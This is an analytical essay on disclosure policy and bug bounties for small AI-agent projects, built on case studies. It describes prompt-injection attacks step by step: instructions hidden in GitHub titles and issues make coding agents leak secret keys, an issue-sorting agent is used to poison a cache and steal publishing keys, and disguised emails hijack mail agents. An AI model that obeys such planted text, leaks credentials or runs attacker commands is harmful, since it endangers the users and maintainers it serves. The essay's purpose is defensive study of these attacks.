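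curl's bug bounty worked well for several years. Between April 2019 and January 2026, it led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000. A typical payment was about $500 for a low-severity flaw and $2,500 for a medium one. Most of the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, an outside fund, which also gave curl 20% of the amount for each bounty. curl had earlier tried to fund bounties through Bountygraph, which was supposed to collect money from companies, but the service shut down soon after starting because too few companies would pay (Stenberg, 2018, *to bounty or not to bounty*).

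The money also attracted people who hoped a plausible report would earn them a few hundred dollars. Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove that incentive, and curl left HackerOne. The project returned to HackerOne in March without rewards, and its current policy is never to pay for reports.

Ending the payments did not solve the problem, since reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate by May. It probably doesn't explain the better quality of the reports either. When someone asked what curl had changed, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Bounties may attract bad reports, but finders who have good tools and want recognition will send plenty of reports without being paid.

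The team's later measures were meant to save its own time. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July, and the maintainers went back to work they enjoyed or took holidays. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He expected a flood of reports afterwards, but only seven came in the first week, including one real, low-severity flaw, according to his weekly email of 8 August 2026.

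By October the team was overloaded again. It decided to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where more people could help assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. He sees no way to avoid that risk, so the team limits it by keeping reports of high- and critical-severity flaws private.

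Mailhand's maintainer could copy the month off more easily than the public handling. As of May 2026, curl had not published a high-severity flaw since October 2023, so a month's delay was unlikely to leave a report of a serious flaw unread, but an agent that reads mail and runs commands has no such record. A pause notice on Mailhand's security page should therefore give an address for reporting flaws that attackers are already using.

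### Why small projects cannot copy it

OpenClaw had no budget to pay for reports, but in February 2026 it still asked people who found flaws to disclose them responsibly. It said the best way to help was to submit code changes.

If Mailhand paid $500 for one valid report a month, the bounty would cost $6,000 a year, and its maintainer would still have to check every invalid report the offer attracted. The maintainer would also have to settle arguments about severity and duplicates, which become more heated when money is at stake. Stenberg advises projects considering a bounty to run every available testing tool first and to have a team.

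Prompt injection makes a small bounty even harder to run. If Mailhand paid for each new wording of the bank-statement email, it would never stop paying. If it paid only for the first report of each attack route, the maintainer would have to decide which reports described the same route, a job a company can employ someone to do.

### What the large AI companies pay for

OpenAI and Google both pay for some prompt injection reports, and both require more than proof that hostile text can steer a model. OpenAI's safety bounty covers third-party text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The bounty pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

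Google seems to exclude prompt injection as a category while paying for certain effects of it, which is close to what Thacker recommends. Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections were out of scope. But Google's examples of qualifying flaws include an indirect injection that unlocks someone's front door through Google Home. Another summarises a person's email and sends the summary to the attacker, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The two outlets give different maximum payments, possibly because one includes bonuses.

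Google's email example is nearly the same as the bank-statement attack. Google could pay someone for reporting it in a Google product, while OpenClaw would probably close a similar report as injection-only. The companies can apply the broader rule because they have people to run the tests and money to limit how many finders they disappoint.

OpenAI's 50% threshold makes reports easier to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Mailhand's maintainer could use the same idea without paying anyone, by asking finders to state how many times they tried an attack and how often it worked.

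But 50% is far too high a threshold for judging danger. If an attacker sent the bank-statement email to all 10,000 Mailhand users and it worked one time in ten, they would get about 1,000 people's statements, yet the attack would not qualify for OpenAI's payment. A low success rate is a fair reason to ask the finder for better evidence, but not to leave the flaw unfixed.

### "Comment and Control"

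In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described using one class of attack against agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub. All three companies paid him bounties. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account.

The agents help developers on GitHub. Claude Code Security Review checks proposed code changes for flaws, Gemini CLI Action helps with "issues" (bug reports and requests), and Copilot Agent can write code to resolve an issue. All three run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a project. These jobs often have access to secret keys that let them use a paid AI model or change the project's code.

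Guan put instructions in text that an outsider can write, such as the title of a proposed change. The agent read the text as part of its normal work, ran the commands and posted the keys back to GitHub, where the attacker could collect them. He called the method "Comment and Control", after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hacked computers, a role GitHub filled in this attack.

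Guan tested Anthropic's agent first, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents could start as soon as the outsider posted the text. With Copilot, someone at the project had to assign the issue to the agent, but the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display to human readers. Guan also got past three protections GitHub had added, which removed secrets from the agent's commands, scanned its changes for keys and restricted its network connections.

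Not every project that used these agents was at risk. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered by changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of a project, though some projects turn that protection off.

| Agent | Payment | Company's reply | Change after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw critical, but said the agent "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation |
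| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337, according to Guan | Accepted the report | None described by Guan |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | $500 | First called it a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened the report | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* lists Google's payment as undisclosed, so the $1,337 figure relies on Guan's account. According to the article, Anthropic received the report in October 2025, raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and paid in November. GitHub paid in March 2026. None of the companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE identifier when Guan published his account.

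A finder may need a lot of persistence. GitHub first closed Guan's report because the issue was already known and, in its view, not a significant risk. Guan then examined Copilot's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter specifically to keep those secrets away from the agent's commands. In the terms used for Mailhand, he turned what looked like an injection-only report into a boundary bypass. GitHub reopened the report but still described the cause as a known design limitation. It said the $500 was thanks for a thoughtful report that had started useful internal discussions.

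Anthropic's reply is harder to reconcile with its decision to rate the flaw critical and change the code. A company can reasonably say that a tool is unsafe to use on text from strangers, if it says so clearly where people install the tool. Guan objects that blocking one command leaves other ways to read the same secrets, and argues that the agent should have only the tools it needs. Developers still running the older version had no advisory to explain any of this, and Guan published about five months after the payment.

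The case for an advisory is weaker for Copilot, because GitHub runs that agent and can change it for everyone. But projects can stay on an old version of Anthropic's tool indefinitely, and an advisory could have listed what to update and which settings to avoid.

The bounties gave Guan a private channel and, eventually, the companies' attention, but they did not produce a complete fix or a public warning. The amounts also did not follow severity very closely. Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it scored at 9.4, while curl's bounty had paid an average of about $1,220 by late 2024, mostly for low- and medium-severity flaws. One payment is not enough to judge Anthropic's whole programme, but it shows that a large company's bounty can pay less than that of a volunteer project with outside funding.

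Mailhand's maintainer would have to spend their own money to match even the $100, but could publish a GitHub advisory for free, which would probably help users more.

The people at risk in this case were maintainers who let an AI agent read what strangers send them. Mailhand's maintainer would take the same risk by using an agent to sort security reports. If that agent had access to the release account, a malicious report could lead to a malicious update for 10,000 people. The agent should work in a separate environment with no keys and no ability to publish. The Node.js newsletter's author, who checks reports with an agent's help, runs it on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

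### Reports that arrive with a patch

Steinberger complains that the security industry rewards people for disclosing flaws but not for fixing them. He would give more credit to someone who found and fixed a flaw in OpenClaw than to someone who filed an advisory with a frightening title. At the CVE forum, Stig Palmquist, who helps coordinate security for the Perl programming language, also called for stronger incentives to fix flaws.

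A trial at curl in November 2026 gives some idea of how much a ready-made patch helps. One of curl's maintainers had signed the project up for OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports at once. Each included a way to reproduce the problem, and many also included a patch.

The team confirmed five vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 findings were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last finding described the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says a few of the patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open on 18 November. He concludes that the reports were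 of high quality but called far too many things vulnerabilities.

At two hours each, 45 reports would take Mailhand's maintainer 90 hours. Understanding a report and deciding whether it matters takes most of the time. Stenberg finds that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw, so a short explanation and a reliable demonstration may save more time than a patch.

Companies have had better results with fixes for their own software. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though someone still reviewed each one. His engineers know the software and chose to look for the flaws. A volunteer who receives a patch from a stranger also has to consider whether it contains malicious code.

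For the approval bug, a patch of a few lines with an automated test would help. For the bank-statement email, the finder could write the confirmation step, which is more work than a typical bug fix and would save the maintainer several evenings. But only the maintainer can decide whether Mailhand's users should have to confirm every message.

Paying for accepted patches would reward more useful work than paying for reports, but it would create new ways to cheat. OpenClaw's maintainers told GitHub that people copied other contributors' code changes to raise their own count of accepted changes, which the project displayed. Some contributors had hundreds of proposed changes open at once. Payment would make both problems worse. The curl project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time, a rule Mailhand could adopt now.

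### Shared help and outside money

Small projects could share people who check reports. Robinson told the CVE forum that security specialists working inside open-source communities or foundations could bridge the gap between finders and maintainers. A team serving 50 small agent projects could keep test mailboxes ready and run each attack 30 or 300 times. No single maintainer wants to set that up for one report. The team would also recognise a reworded version of an attack it had seen in another project.

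Such a team would hold details of unfixed flaws in all 50 projects, so an attacker who broke into its records would gain far more than they would from one maintainer's inbox. The team would also have to learn each project's rules. Mailhand's maintainer would still make the final decision about defaults and publish the release.

Software can do some of the first checks. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a tool her team is developing for maintainers. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the claimed severity against the project's policy and writes a summary for a person to review. MINT would immediately catch an invented function. It would help less with the bank-statement email, which involves no faulty function. Whether that email shows a flaw depends on what Mailhand's users expect.

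The main difficulty is paying for any of this. OpenClaw now has help that Mailhand is unlikely to get. NVIDIA contributed engineering time, Tencent supplied full-time maintainers, and OpenAI provides free use of its models and a tool for finding flaws. Steinberger says companies that run OpenClaw in production are among those helping to secure it. Nobody runs Mailhand in production, and its 10,000 home users have no security budgets.

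Companies may not pay for support even when they use a project widely. During the month when curl paused reports, its team continued to help paying customers. This gave any worried company a reason to buy a support contract, but none did. Stenberg takes this as a sign that companies weren't worried, though some may not have known about the pause.

OpenClaw's maintainers said the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund taught them security practices and what to ask of AI tools, and introduced them to other people with the same problems. Similar training would suit Mailhand's maintainer well, and it costs a funder less than a bounty. A funder with more to spend would probably protect users better by paying for a few hours of the maintainer's time each week than by paying finders to send more reports.

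## What happened to users when flaws were reported privately or published?

In January 2026, people who had found serious flaws in two open-source agents reported them privately. OpenClaw's maintainers added a fix to their code about two days later. The company that makes Cline, a coding agent, gave no substantive answer for 39 days, during which someone appears to have used the flaw to steal a key for publishing new versions. Neither project had a solo maintainer, but both cases have detailed timelines, and someone working alone could easily repeat Cline's mistakes.

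### Cline's unanswered report

Cline is an AI agent that works inside a programmer's code editor. On 21 December 2025, shortly after the company celebrated five million installations, Cline's developers set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new issues in Cline's GitHub repository. This agent received each issue's title as part of its prompt and could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore give it instructions by opening an issue, much as Aonan Guan did with other agents in "Comment and Control".

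Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes how an outsider could use an issue title to attack Cline's users. The agent that sorted issues had no access to the publishing keys, but it shared a cache (temporary storage) with an automated job that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker could have the agent run a program that filled the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, and then put altered files in their place. The nightly job would load those files and expose its keys to the attacker, who could also use them to publish the version that ordinary users install.

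Khan, a security researcher, reported this on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting form and by email to the security address on Cline's trust page. A week later he emailed one of Cline's developers, after another researcher had tried to get the team's attention on Discord. On 18 January he wrote to the chief executive on X. He sent a last email on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published the details on 9 February, 39 days after his first report.

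According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), a reconstruction from archived GitHub records, Cline deleted the issue-sorting job about 30 minutes later. This was the most urgent part of the fix, and the flaw had been open for 50 days. The next day Cline told Khan that it had also stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache and had replaced its keys.

On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working keys for two of the places where Cline publishes its software. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all the old keys, that an audit had found no unauthorised releases, and that users didn't need to do anything. But Cline had deleted the wrong npm key, and the exposed one still worked.

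At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw without being asked. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated and revoked the right key.

The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the bad version, according to The Hacker News (2026). As usual with download counts, the number of people affected was probably lower. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. A researcher at Endor Labs judged the impact to be low, because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its gateway. Cline's code editor extensions, which most people think of as Cline, were unaffected.

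Users were lucky that the intruder didn't install something worse. The intruder could have used the same key to publish a program that stole passwords, and advisories would have reached many people too late. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) is dated 19 February, two days after Cline dealt with the release.

### The break-in before publication

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that Khan disclosed the flaw on 9 February and that an unknown actor exploited it eight days later. In outline, this looks like a case against publishing.

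But the attack had begun 12 days before Khan's post. Bargury found that on 28 January an account named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the i in GitHub, opened an issue containing the attack. The issue was closed within about five minutes and retitled "user error". Khan had separately noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces left by a tool he had published for this kind of cache attack.

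The timing also makes it unlikely that someone stole the key after reading Khan's post. A reader would have had about half an hour to get instructions to the sorting agent before Cline deleted the agent. The altered files would then have had to stay in the cache until the nightly job ran at around 2 a.m. UTC, and Cline stopped that job from using the cache on the same day.

The intruder probably learned of the flaw from Khan anyway. Khan had tested the attack on a public copy of Cline's repository, so anyone could read his test issues from 2 January onwards. Bargury thinks the intruder was watching Khan's activity on GitHub. This isn't certain, because the security company Aikido had already publicly described the same type of mistake. But the private report gave Cline's users little protection while the working attack was in a public repository. Someone testing a flaw in Mailhand should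 use a private copy.

Bargury suspects that a bug bounty hunter, rather than a criminal, was responsible for the unauthorised release. The account involved had just tested a repository that the software company New Relic set up for people who look for flaws, and the release installed a legitimate program. Khan says only that the person who published the release was presumably the one who had exploited the flaw.

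Publication could still have affected when the intruder used the key, because someone who saw Cline replacing its keys might have wanted to use the last one before it stopped working. But Cline's silence looks like the larger cause. If the company had deleted the sorting job within 26 days of the report, the issue opened on 28 January would have had no effect. Cline later told Khan that "our response time to your initial report was unacceptable".

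Prompt injection in Cline had also been reported earlier. Mindgard's *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025) describes how instructions in a source code file could make the agent leak secret keys through a network command, which Cline treated as safe and ran without the user's approval. Mindgard reported the flaw on 27 August 2025 and published it 83 days later, on 18 November.

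A company with a trust page and a chief executive failed to read its security inbox, so even a staffed project may not respond to reports. Mailhand's maintainer could miss a report just as easily and has nobody else to notice the mistake. It is also easy to make a mistake when replacing keys late in the evening, so the maintainer should try the old key afterwards to check that the registry rejects it. Cline has since changed its npm publishing so that GitHub's automated jobs can prove their identity without a stored key. Mailhand's maintainer could do the same, provided that strangers' text can't reach those jobs.

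Khan advised Cline's users to turn off automatic updates until the company had confirmed that its keys were safe. That was sound advice for those few weeks, although automatic updates usually protect people. Home users who followed it would also have needed to find out when it was safe to turn updates back on.

### OpenClaw's CVE-2026-25253

OpenClaw's best-known flaw of that January let the owner of a malicious website collect a visiting user's login token, and it didn't depend on prompt injection. Users can manage their agent through a control page in the browser, which connects to the gateway. The page accepted a new gateway address from a link and immediately connected to it, sending the user's token.

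depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how the attacker could then reach an agent that accepted connections only from its own computer. The website could use the visitor's browser to connect to the gateway, because the gateway didn't check which site a connection came from. With the stolen token, the attacker could turn off approval prompts, move commands out of the sandbox and run anything on the machine.

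Any program with a web page and a login could have this bug, and the fix was also ordinary. The control page now asks before connecting to a new address. The case is a useful comparison because coordinated disclosure was designed for this kind of flaw. The bug resembles Mailhand's approval bug much more than the bank-statement email.

Accounts of the case disagree about its dates. The most precise dates come from the security company Ethiack, which found the flaw with an AI testing tool, and from OpenClaw's release data. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) gives Ethiack's timeline, the update feed for OpenClaw's Mac app (OpenClaw, 2026) gives the release time, and *CVE-2026-25253* (MITRE, 2026) gives the time of the CVE record.

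| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January, 18:02 | Ethiack reports the flaw to OpenClaw's maintainers |
| 27 January, 17:12 | Ethiack submits a fix, as the maintainers had asked |
| 28 January, 21:32 | The fix enters OpenClaw's public code |
| 29 January | Date on Ethiack's post, which links to working attack code |
| 30 January, 05:24 | Version 2026.1.29 appears in the Mac update feed |
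| 1 February | depthfirst publishes its account, and MITRE publishes the CVE record |
| 2 February, 23:41 | GitHub adds the advisory to its reviewed database |

Based on these times, the maintainers took 51.5 hours to fix the code and about three and a half days to get a release to Mac users. Admin By Request, a security vendor, says the patch arrived less than 24 hours after the initial report. That may refer to a separate report of the same flaw by depthfirst, which doesn't say when it reported it, but it can't be right for Ethiack's report.

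The date of publication is also disputed. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* names a SecurityWeek article of 3 February as the first public disclosure, but both finders had published by then. The advisory's date is confusing because there were two entries. GitHub published GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026) early on 2 February and withdrew it about 20 hours later. It is a duplicate of GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), which remains in place.

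Attack code may have been public before the release, so a few hours matter. If Ethiack's post went up with its code on 29 January, Mac users waited between five and 29 hours for a version that fixed the flaw. But the post uses the name OpenClaw, which the project adopted only at the end of that week, so Ethiack must have edited the post later and could have added the code then. Other users may have received the release at a slightly different time.

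The public source patch counted as disclosure under Project Zero's standard, and it came almost 32 hours before the release appeared in the Mac feed. Mailhand's maintainer could avoid this gap by releasing a new version as soon as the fix is in the public code.

OpenClaw's release notes for version 2026.1.29 list several security changes but not this one. Leaving out the details, as Willy Tarreau does, can slow attackers, but it makes less sense when the person who found the flaw is about to publish it. The notes are then one of the few places where users might learn that the update is urgent.

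No attacks were known when CISA assessed the flaw on 3 February, and the agency recorded only that demonstration code existed. Some attacks could have gone unnoticed, but the quick fix probably helped, as did the finder's patch, which a maintainer needed only to review. A solo maintainer who reads a report promptly could handle a flaw like this nearly as fast.

Keeping the flaw private for much longer might not have worked. Ethiack's tool found it in about an hour and 40 minutes, and depthfirst's code scanner found it independently the same month.

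### "ClawJacked"

Four weeks later, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) published another attack that let a website take over OpenClaw, which became known as "ClawJacked". When the user visits a malicious website, a script on the page connects to the gateway on the user's computer and guesses the password hundreds of times a second. OpenClaw limited wrong guesses from elsewhere but not from the same computer, and it approved new devices on that computer without asking. After guessing the password, the attacker could read messages and files and, through connected devices, run commands.

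This was another boundary bypass with an ordinary fix. Oasis reported it privately, and OpenClaw's maintainers rated it high severity and released a fix within 24 hours. Oasis rightly called this impressive for a volunteer-driven project. Mailhand's maintainer doesn't have OpenClaw's staff, so 24 hours isn't a reasonable target for Mailhand.

The two flaws were related. On 1 February, depthfirst disclosed that OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections from any website. OpenClaw's January fix stopped the control page from giving away the token, but some form of the gateway weakness evidently remained, because the Oasis attack began with the same kind of connection. For 25 days, anyone who read depthfirst's post carefully, including attackers, had a good place to look for the next flaw. This is a reason for maintainers to fix every step of a published attack, even if fixing one step is enough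 to stop it.

Users had very little time to react. OpenClaw numbers its versions by date, and the fix came in 2026.2.25, so Oasis seems to have published about a day after the release. Project Zero waits 30 days after a fix to give users time to install it. Oasis didn't provide code for the attack, but a competent programmer could have rebuilt it from the description. Victims would also have struggled to discover an attack afterwards, because the gateway didn't log failed guesses from the same computer.

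Later accounts made two mistakes about the fix, and the second could have done harm. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) names 2026.2.26 as the fixed version, so anyone who followed it would have installed a slightly newer release than necessary. Admin By Request identifies ClawJacked as CVE-2026-25253. That record covers only versions before 2026.1.29, so someone who checked a mid-February version against it would have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

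### The warnings about exposed installations

The public warnings of January 2026 were about the many people who had put OpenClaw on rented servers that anyone on the internet could reach. An embargo could not have hidden these servers, because scanners could find them.

Two design choices in OpenClaw made this dangerous. If the user hadn't set a password or token, the gateway let anyone in. It also trusted connections from its own computer. In a common server setup, a program called a reverse proxy receives traffic from the internet and passes it on, so every visitor appeared to come from the proxy's local address. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) reports that the maintainers fixed both problems in the code on 26 January.

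Jamieson O'Reilly reported the proxy problem and warned people publicly, and soon afterwards became OpenClaw's head of security. He told Krebs on Security (2026) that a quick search turned up hundreds of exposed servers. An intruder could read months of private messages, take every password and key the agent used, and change what the owner saw. Bitdefender also traced the exposure to trust in local connections, but noted that many installations were properly secured.

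Several companies then tried to count them:

- Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* (2026) found 635 control pages that it could reach between 26 and 28 January. A few servers also displayed files containing the keys to people's Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp accounts.
- Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports growth from about 1,000 installations to 21,639 in under a week, up to 31 January. Most of them still asked for a token before letting a visitor do anything.
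- Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, gives more than 30,000 for the period from 27 January to 8 February.

Of these figures, only the rise within Censys' own count is good evidence of growth, and it mostly reflects new people installing OpenClaw. It doesn't mean existing users were ignoring the warnings.

Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy that behaved like an OpenClaw gateway, and attackers began probing it within minutes. Some asked for an old version of the connection protocol, apparently to find servers without the latest fixes. Others tried to read the configuration file and chat history. Two-thirds of the traffic came from a single internet address, so there may have been few attackers. The decoy also can't show how many real servers they broke into.

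OpenClaw's most useful response was probably to change the program. Version 2026.1.29 removed the option of running the gateway without a login, strengthened the security warning during setup, and added a check that alerted users if their gateway was exposed. These changes could reach people who had never heard of O'Reilly, but only if they updated. On 9 February the rating company SecurityScorecard still counted tens of thousands of installations exposed to takeover, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

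For this kind of problem, an early public warning has few drawbacks. Users can immediately take the server off the internet or set a password, and attackers can find the servers without the warning. Mailhand's users could also guard against the bank-statement email now by disconnecting their files, but they would lose a feature they wanted, whereas few people want to let strangers control their agent.

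### Agents that read email

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence on the bank-statement email in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*. They tested 63 real applications that use a language model to handle email and hijacked all of them. The attacker needed only the victim's email address.

The attack disguised an email as a technical notice about the state of the mailbox, so the agent treated forwarding or deleting messages as a necessary repair rather than an order from a stranger. In 480 controlled trials, it worked 73.5% of the time. Older attacks, which just told the agent to do something else, worked 4.6% to 8.1% of the time.

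Suppose Mailhand's maintainer checks a report by trying an attack three times, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is about 98% (1 − 0.265³) with the new method, but between 13% and 22% with the older attacks. A maintainer who copied an old example from the internet and watched it fail three times could easily conclude that Mailhand was safe. A finder who sends the exact email that worked makes that mistake less likely and saves the maintainer a lot of time.

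Wu and colleagues contacted 67 vendors. Twenty-two formally acknowledged the risk, including the makers of all four major agent frameworks in the study, and the disclosures led to 16 CVE identifiers. The other 45 may have rejected the report, ignored it or still been considering it. Neither the acknowledgements nor the identifiers show how many products became safer, because a vendor can acknowledge a risk without fixing it, and one vendor can receive several identifiers.

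The researchers found that an agent can defend against the attack by checking the real state of the mailbox before acting on a message that claims something is wrong with it. This blocked the attack effectively in their prototype, but existing applications did not make this check when the paper came out. Their users were therefore exposed to a published attack without the only defence known to work against it.

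Publishing was still reasonable, because developers can't build a check they haven't heard of.

### The CAI framework

The company Alias Robotics maintains Cybersecurity AI (CAI), an open-source framework for agents that look for security flaws. The agents can run commands and visit websites that may be hostile, so a website can try to turn an agent against its user. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) demonstrated this in *Cybersecurity AI* with 14 variants of an attack. A web page presented a hidden command as evidence of a security flaw, and the agent decoded the command and prepared to run it. An attacker could have taken control of the user's machine in under 20 seconds.

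CAI already marked text from websites as data that the model should not obey. The model sometimes treated the markers as a sign that the text was trustworthy, which is a good reason to test such a defence before relying on it.

The finders and the maintainer were on the same side here. Mayoral-Vilches of Alias Robotics and Rynning of Oracle published the flaw along with a four-layer defence. In their tests, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 100% to zero, with false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Those tests used attacks they already knew, so the defence is best seen as a fix for those 14 attacks and some protection against similar ones.

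OpenClaw could fix a related problem more firmly because it had a clear boundary to repair. A manipulated model could change protected settings because the guard relied on a list of forbidden settings, which fell out of date as the program grew. According to OSV, the maintainers replaced it with a list of permitted settings, so the guard now blocks changes to any setting not on the list. Mailhand's maintainer could similarly let the agent write only to addresses the user has approved. That wouldn't stop every misuse, but rewording the attack wouldn't get around it.

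Joint publication would suit Mailhand well if a finder were willing. The finder could explain the attack, the maintainer could explain what the new version does about it, and users would have one account instead of two conflicting ones.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Maintainer | Class of flaw | From report to fix | From publication to fix | Known exploitation | Users affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
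| Cline | Company | Injection into an agent with too much access to the release system | 39 days, or 47 for the stolen key | About 30 minutes, or 8 days for the stolen key | Yes, with signs of it before publication | Roughly 4,000 downloads |
| OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253 | Several maintainers | Boundary bypass (web flaw) | 2 days in the code, 3.5 to a release | Code fixed the day before; release up to about a day after | None known on 3 February | Unknown |
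| OpenClaw, "ClawJacked" | Several maintainers | Boundary bypass (web flaw) | Under 1 day | Fixed before publication | None reported by Oasis | Unknown |
| Exposed OpenClaw servers | Several maintainers | Insecure default and login bypass | Unknown; code fixed on 26 January | Unknown | Attempts against a decoy | 21,639 servers reachable on 31 January, most asking for a token |
| Email agents | Many vendors | Design weakness | Unknown; 22 of 67 vendors acknowledged it | Tested applications still lacked the defence | None reported | Unknown |
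| CAI | Company | Injection leading to commands | Unknown | Fix published with the flaw | Only the authors' tests | Unknown |

The Cline case has the clearest evidence that publishing a flaw led to its fix. The company did nothing visible for 39 days, then deleted the faulty job half an hour after Khan's post. It's hard to think of another explanation for that timing, and Cline didn't offer one. So publication can prompt a fix from an organisation that is able to act but isn't paying attention. It would help much less if the maintainer were in hospital or nobody knew how to fix the flaw.

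Finders reported both the Cline and OpenClaw flaws privately, so private reporting can't explain why OpenClaw took two days to fix its flaw and Cline took 39. OpenClaw's maintainers read the report, received a ready-made patch and had a simple bug to fix, while much of the security industry was watching them. Any of these could explain the difference.

The same problem makes it hard to compare types of flaw. The two web flaws were fixed within days, while most of the email vendors hadn't acknowledged the report. That fits the argument that coordinated disclosure works better for a boundary bypass than for a design weakness. But both web flaws come from one unusually responsive project, and Cline's flaw was slow to be fixed even though its developers could fix it by deleting a file.

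None of these finders published a working attack without first trying to tell the maintainer, so the cases can't show what would have happened if Khan had published on 1 January. Cline might have reacted in 30 minutes then too, leaving the intruder no time to act. Or nobody might have been at work because of the public holiday, and the nightly job would have run with an attacker's files in it.

Successful private disclosure is probably under-represented in these cases, because a report that leads to a quiet fix rarely gets a long blog post. So are reports to tiny projects that nobody answered or wrote about. Ethiack, depthfirst and Oasis all sell security products, so they have a reason to choose famous targets and describe the danger vividly. Their timelines are still useful, particularly where the project's own records agree with them.

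"None known" is weak evidence that users were safe. Researchers found the Cline intruder because GitHub's activity is public and someone searched the archives, but nobody can search 10,000 home computers that way. If an email had made Mailhand forward a bank statement, the only trace might be a message in the user's sent folder, and an agent that can send mail may be able to delete that message. Attacks on Flowise were confirmed only months after the flaw became known.

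All six cases involve a company or a group of maintainers, so none shows how long a solo maintainer takes to respond. Response times ranged from under a day to 39 days, which is too wide a range to use as an estimate for solo maintainers.

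## How long should a report stay under embargo?

An embargo hides a flaw from attackers who haven't found it, but it also stops users from protecting themselves. It works well if the maintainer finishes a fix before anyone else notices the flaw, and badly if nobody is working on a fix or no fix exists.

### A simple model

Consider the number of days on which an average user runs a vulnerable copy of Mailhand while attackers know about the flaw. Suppose attackers find a secret flaw at a steady rate of r per day, so the chance that they know about it after t days is 1 − e^(−rt). If a private fix takes F days, adding up this chance over the whole period gives the expected number of days when attackers know about the flaw and users have no fix:

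F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

The model assumes that attackers learn of the flaw on the day of release, because anyone can compare the new code with the old. Users install the update at a rate of u per day, so the average user stays exposed for another 1/u days. If the finder publishes immediately instead, attackers know from the start and the fix takes f days. The totals are:

private report: F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r + 1/u

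immediate publication: f + 1/u

The numbers below are illustrative. With r = 0.02, attackers take 50 days on average to find the flaw. With u = 0.1, users take ten days on average to update.

| Situation | Private report first | Immediate publication |
|---|---|---|
| The fix takes 3 days either way | 10.1 days | 13 days |
| The maintainer ignores a private report for 39 days, but publication brings a fix in 1 day | 21.9 days | 11 days |
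| No fix exists, and users switch the feature off at a rate of 0.02 per day once warned | About 365 days, if the warning comes after a year | 50 days |

The first row fits Mailhand's approval bug. Attackers have only a 6% chance of finding it within three days, so secrecy spares the average user almost three days of exposure. The second row uses the 39 days that Cline left its report without a real answer. Publication does better there because it gets the maintainer's attention. At these rates, the two approaches are equally good when the private fix takes about ten days. If a public fix would take a week, secrecy is better as long as the private fix takes less than 29 days.

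The third row shows the bank-statement email. After a year of silence, attackers have known about the problem for 315 days on average, and users still need another 50 days to respond to the warning. A shorter silence does less harm, but in this model any delay before the warning only adds exposure.

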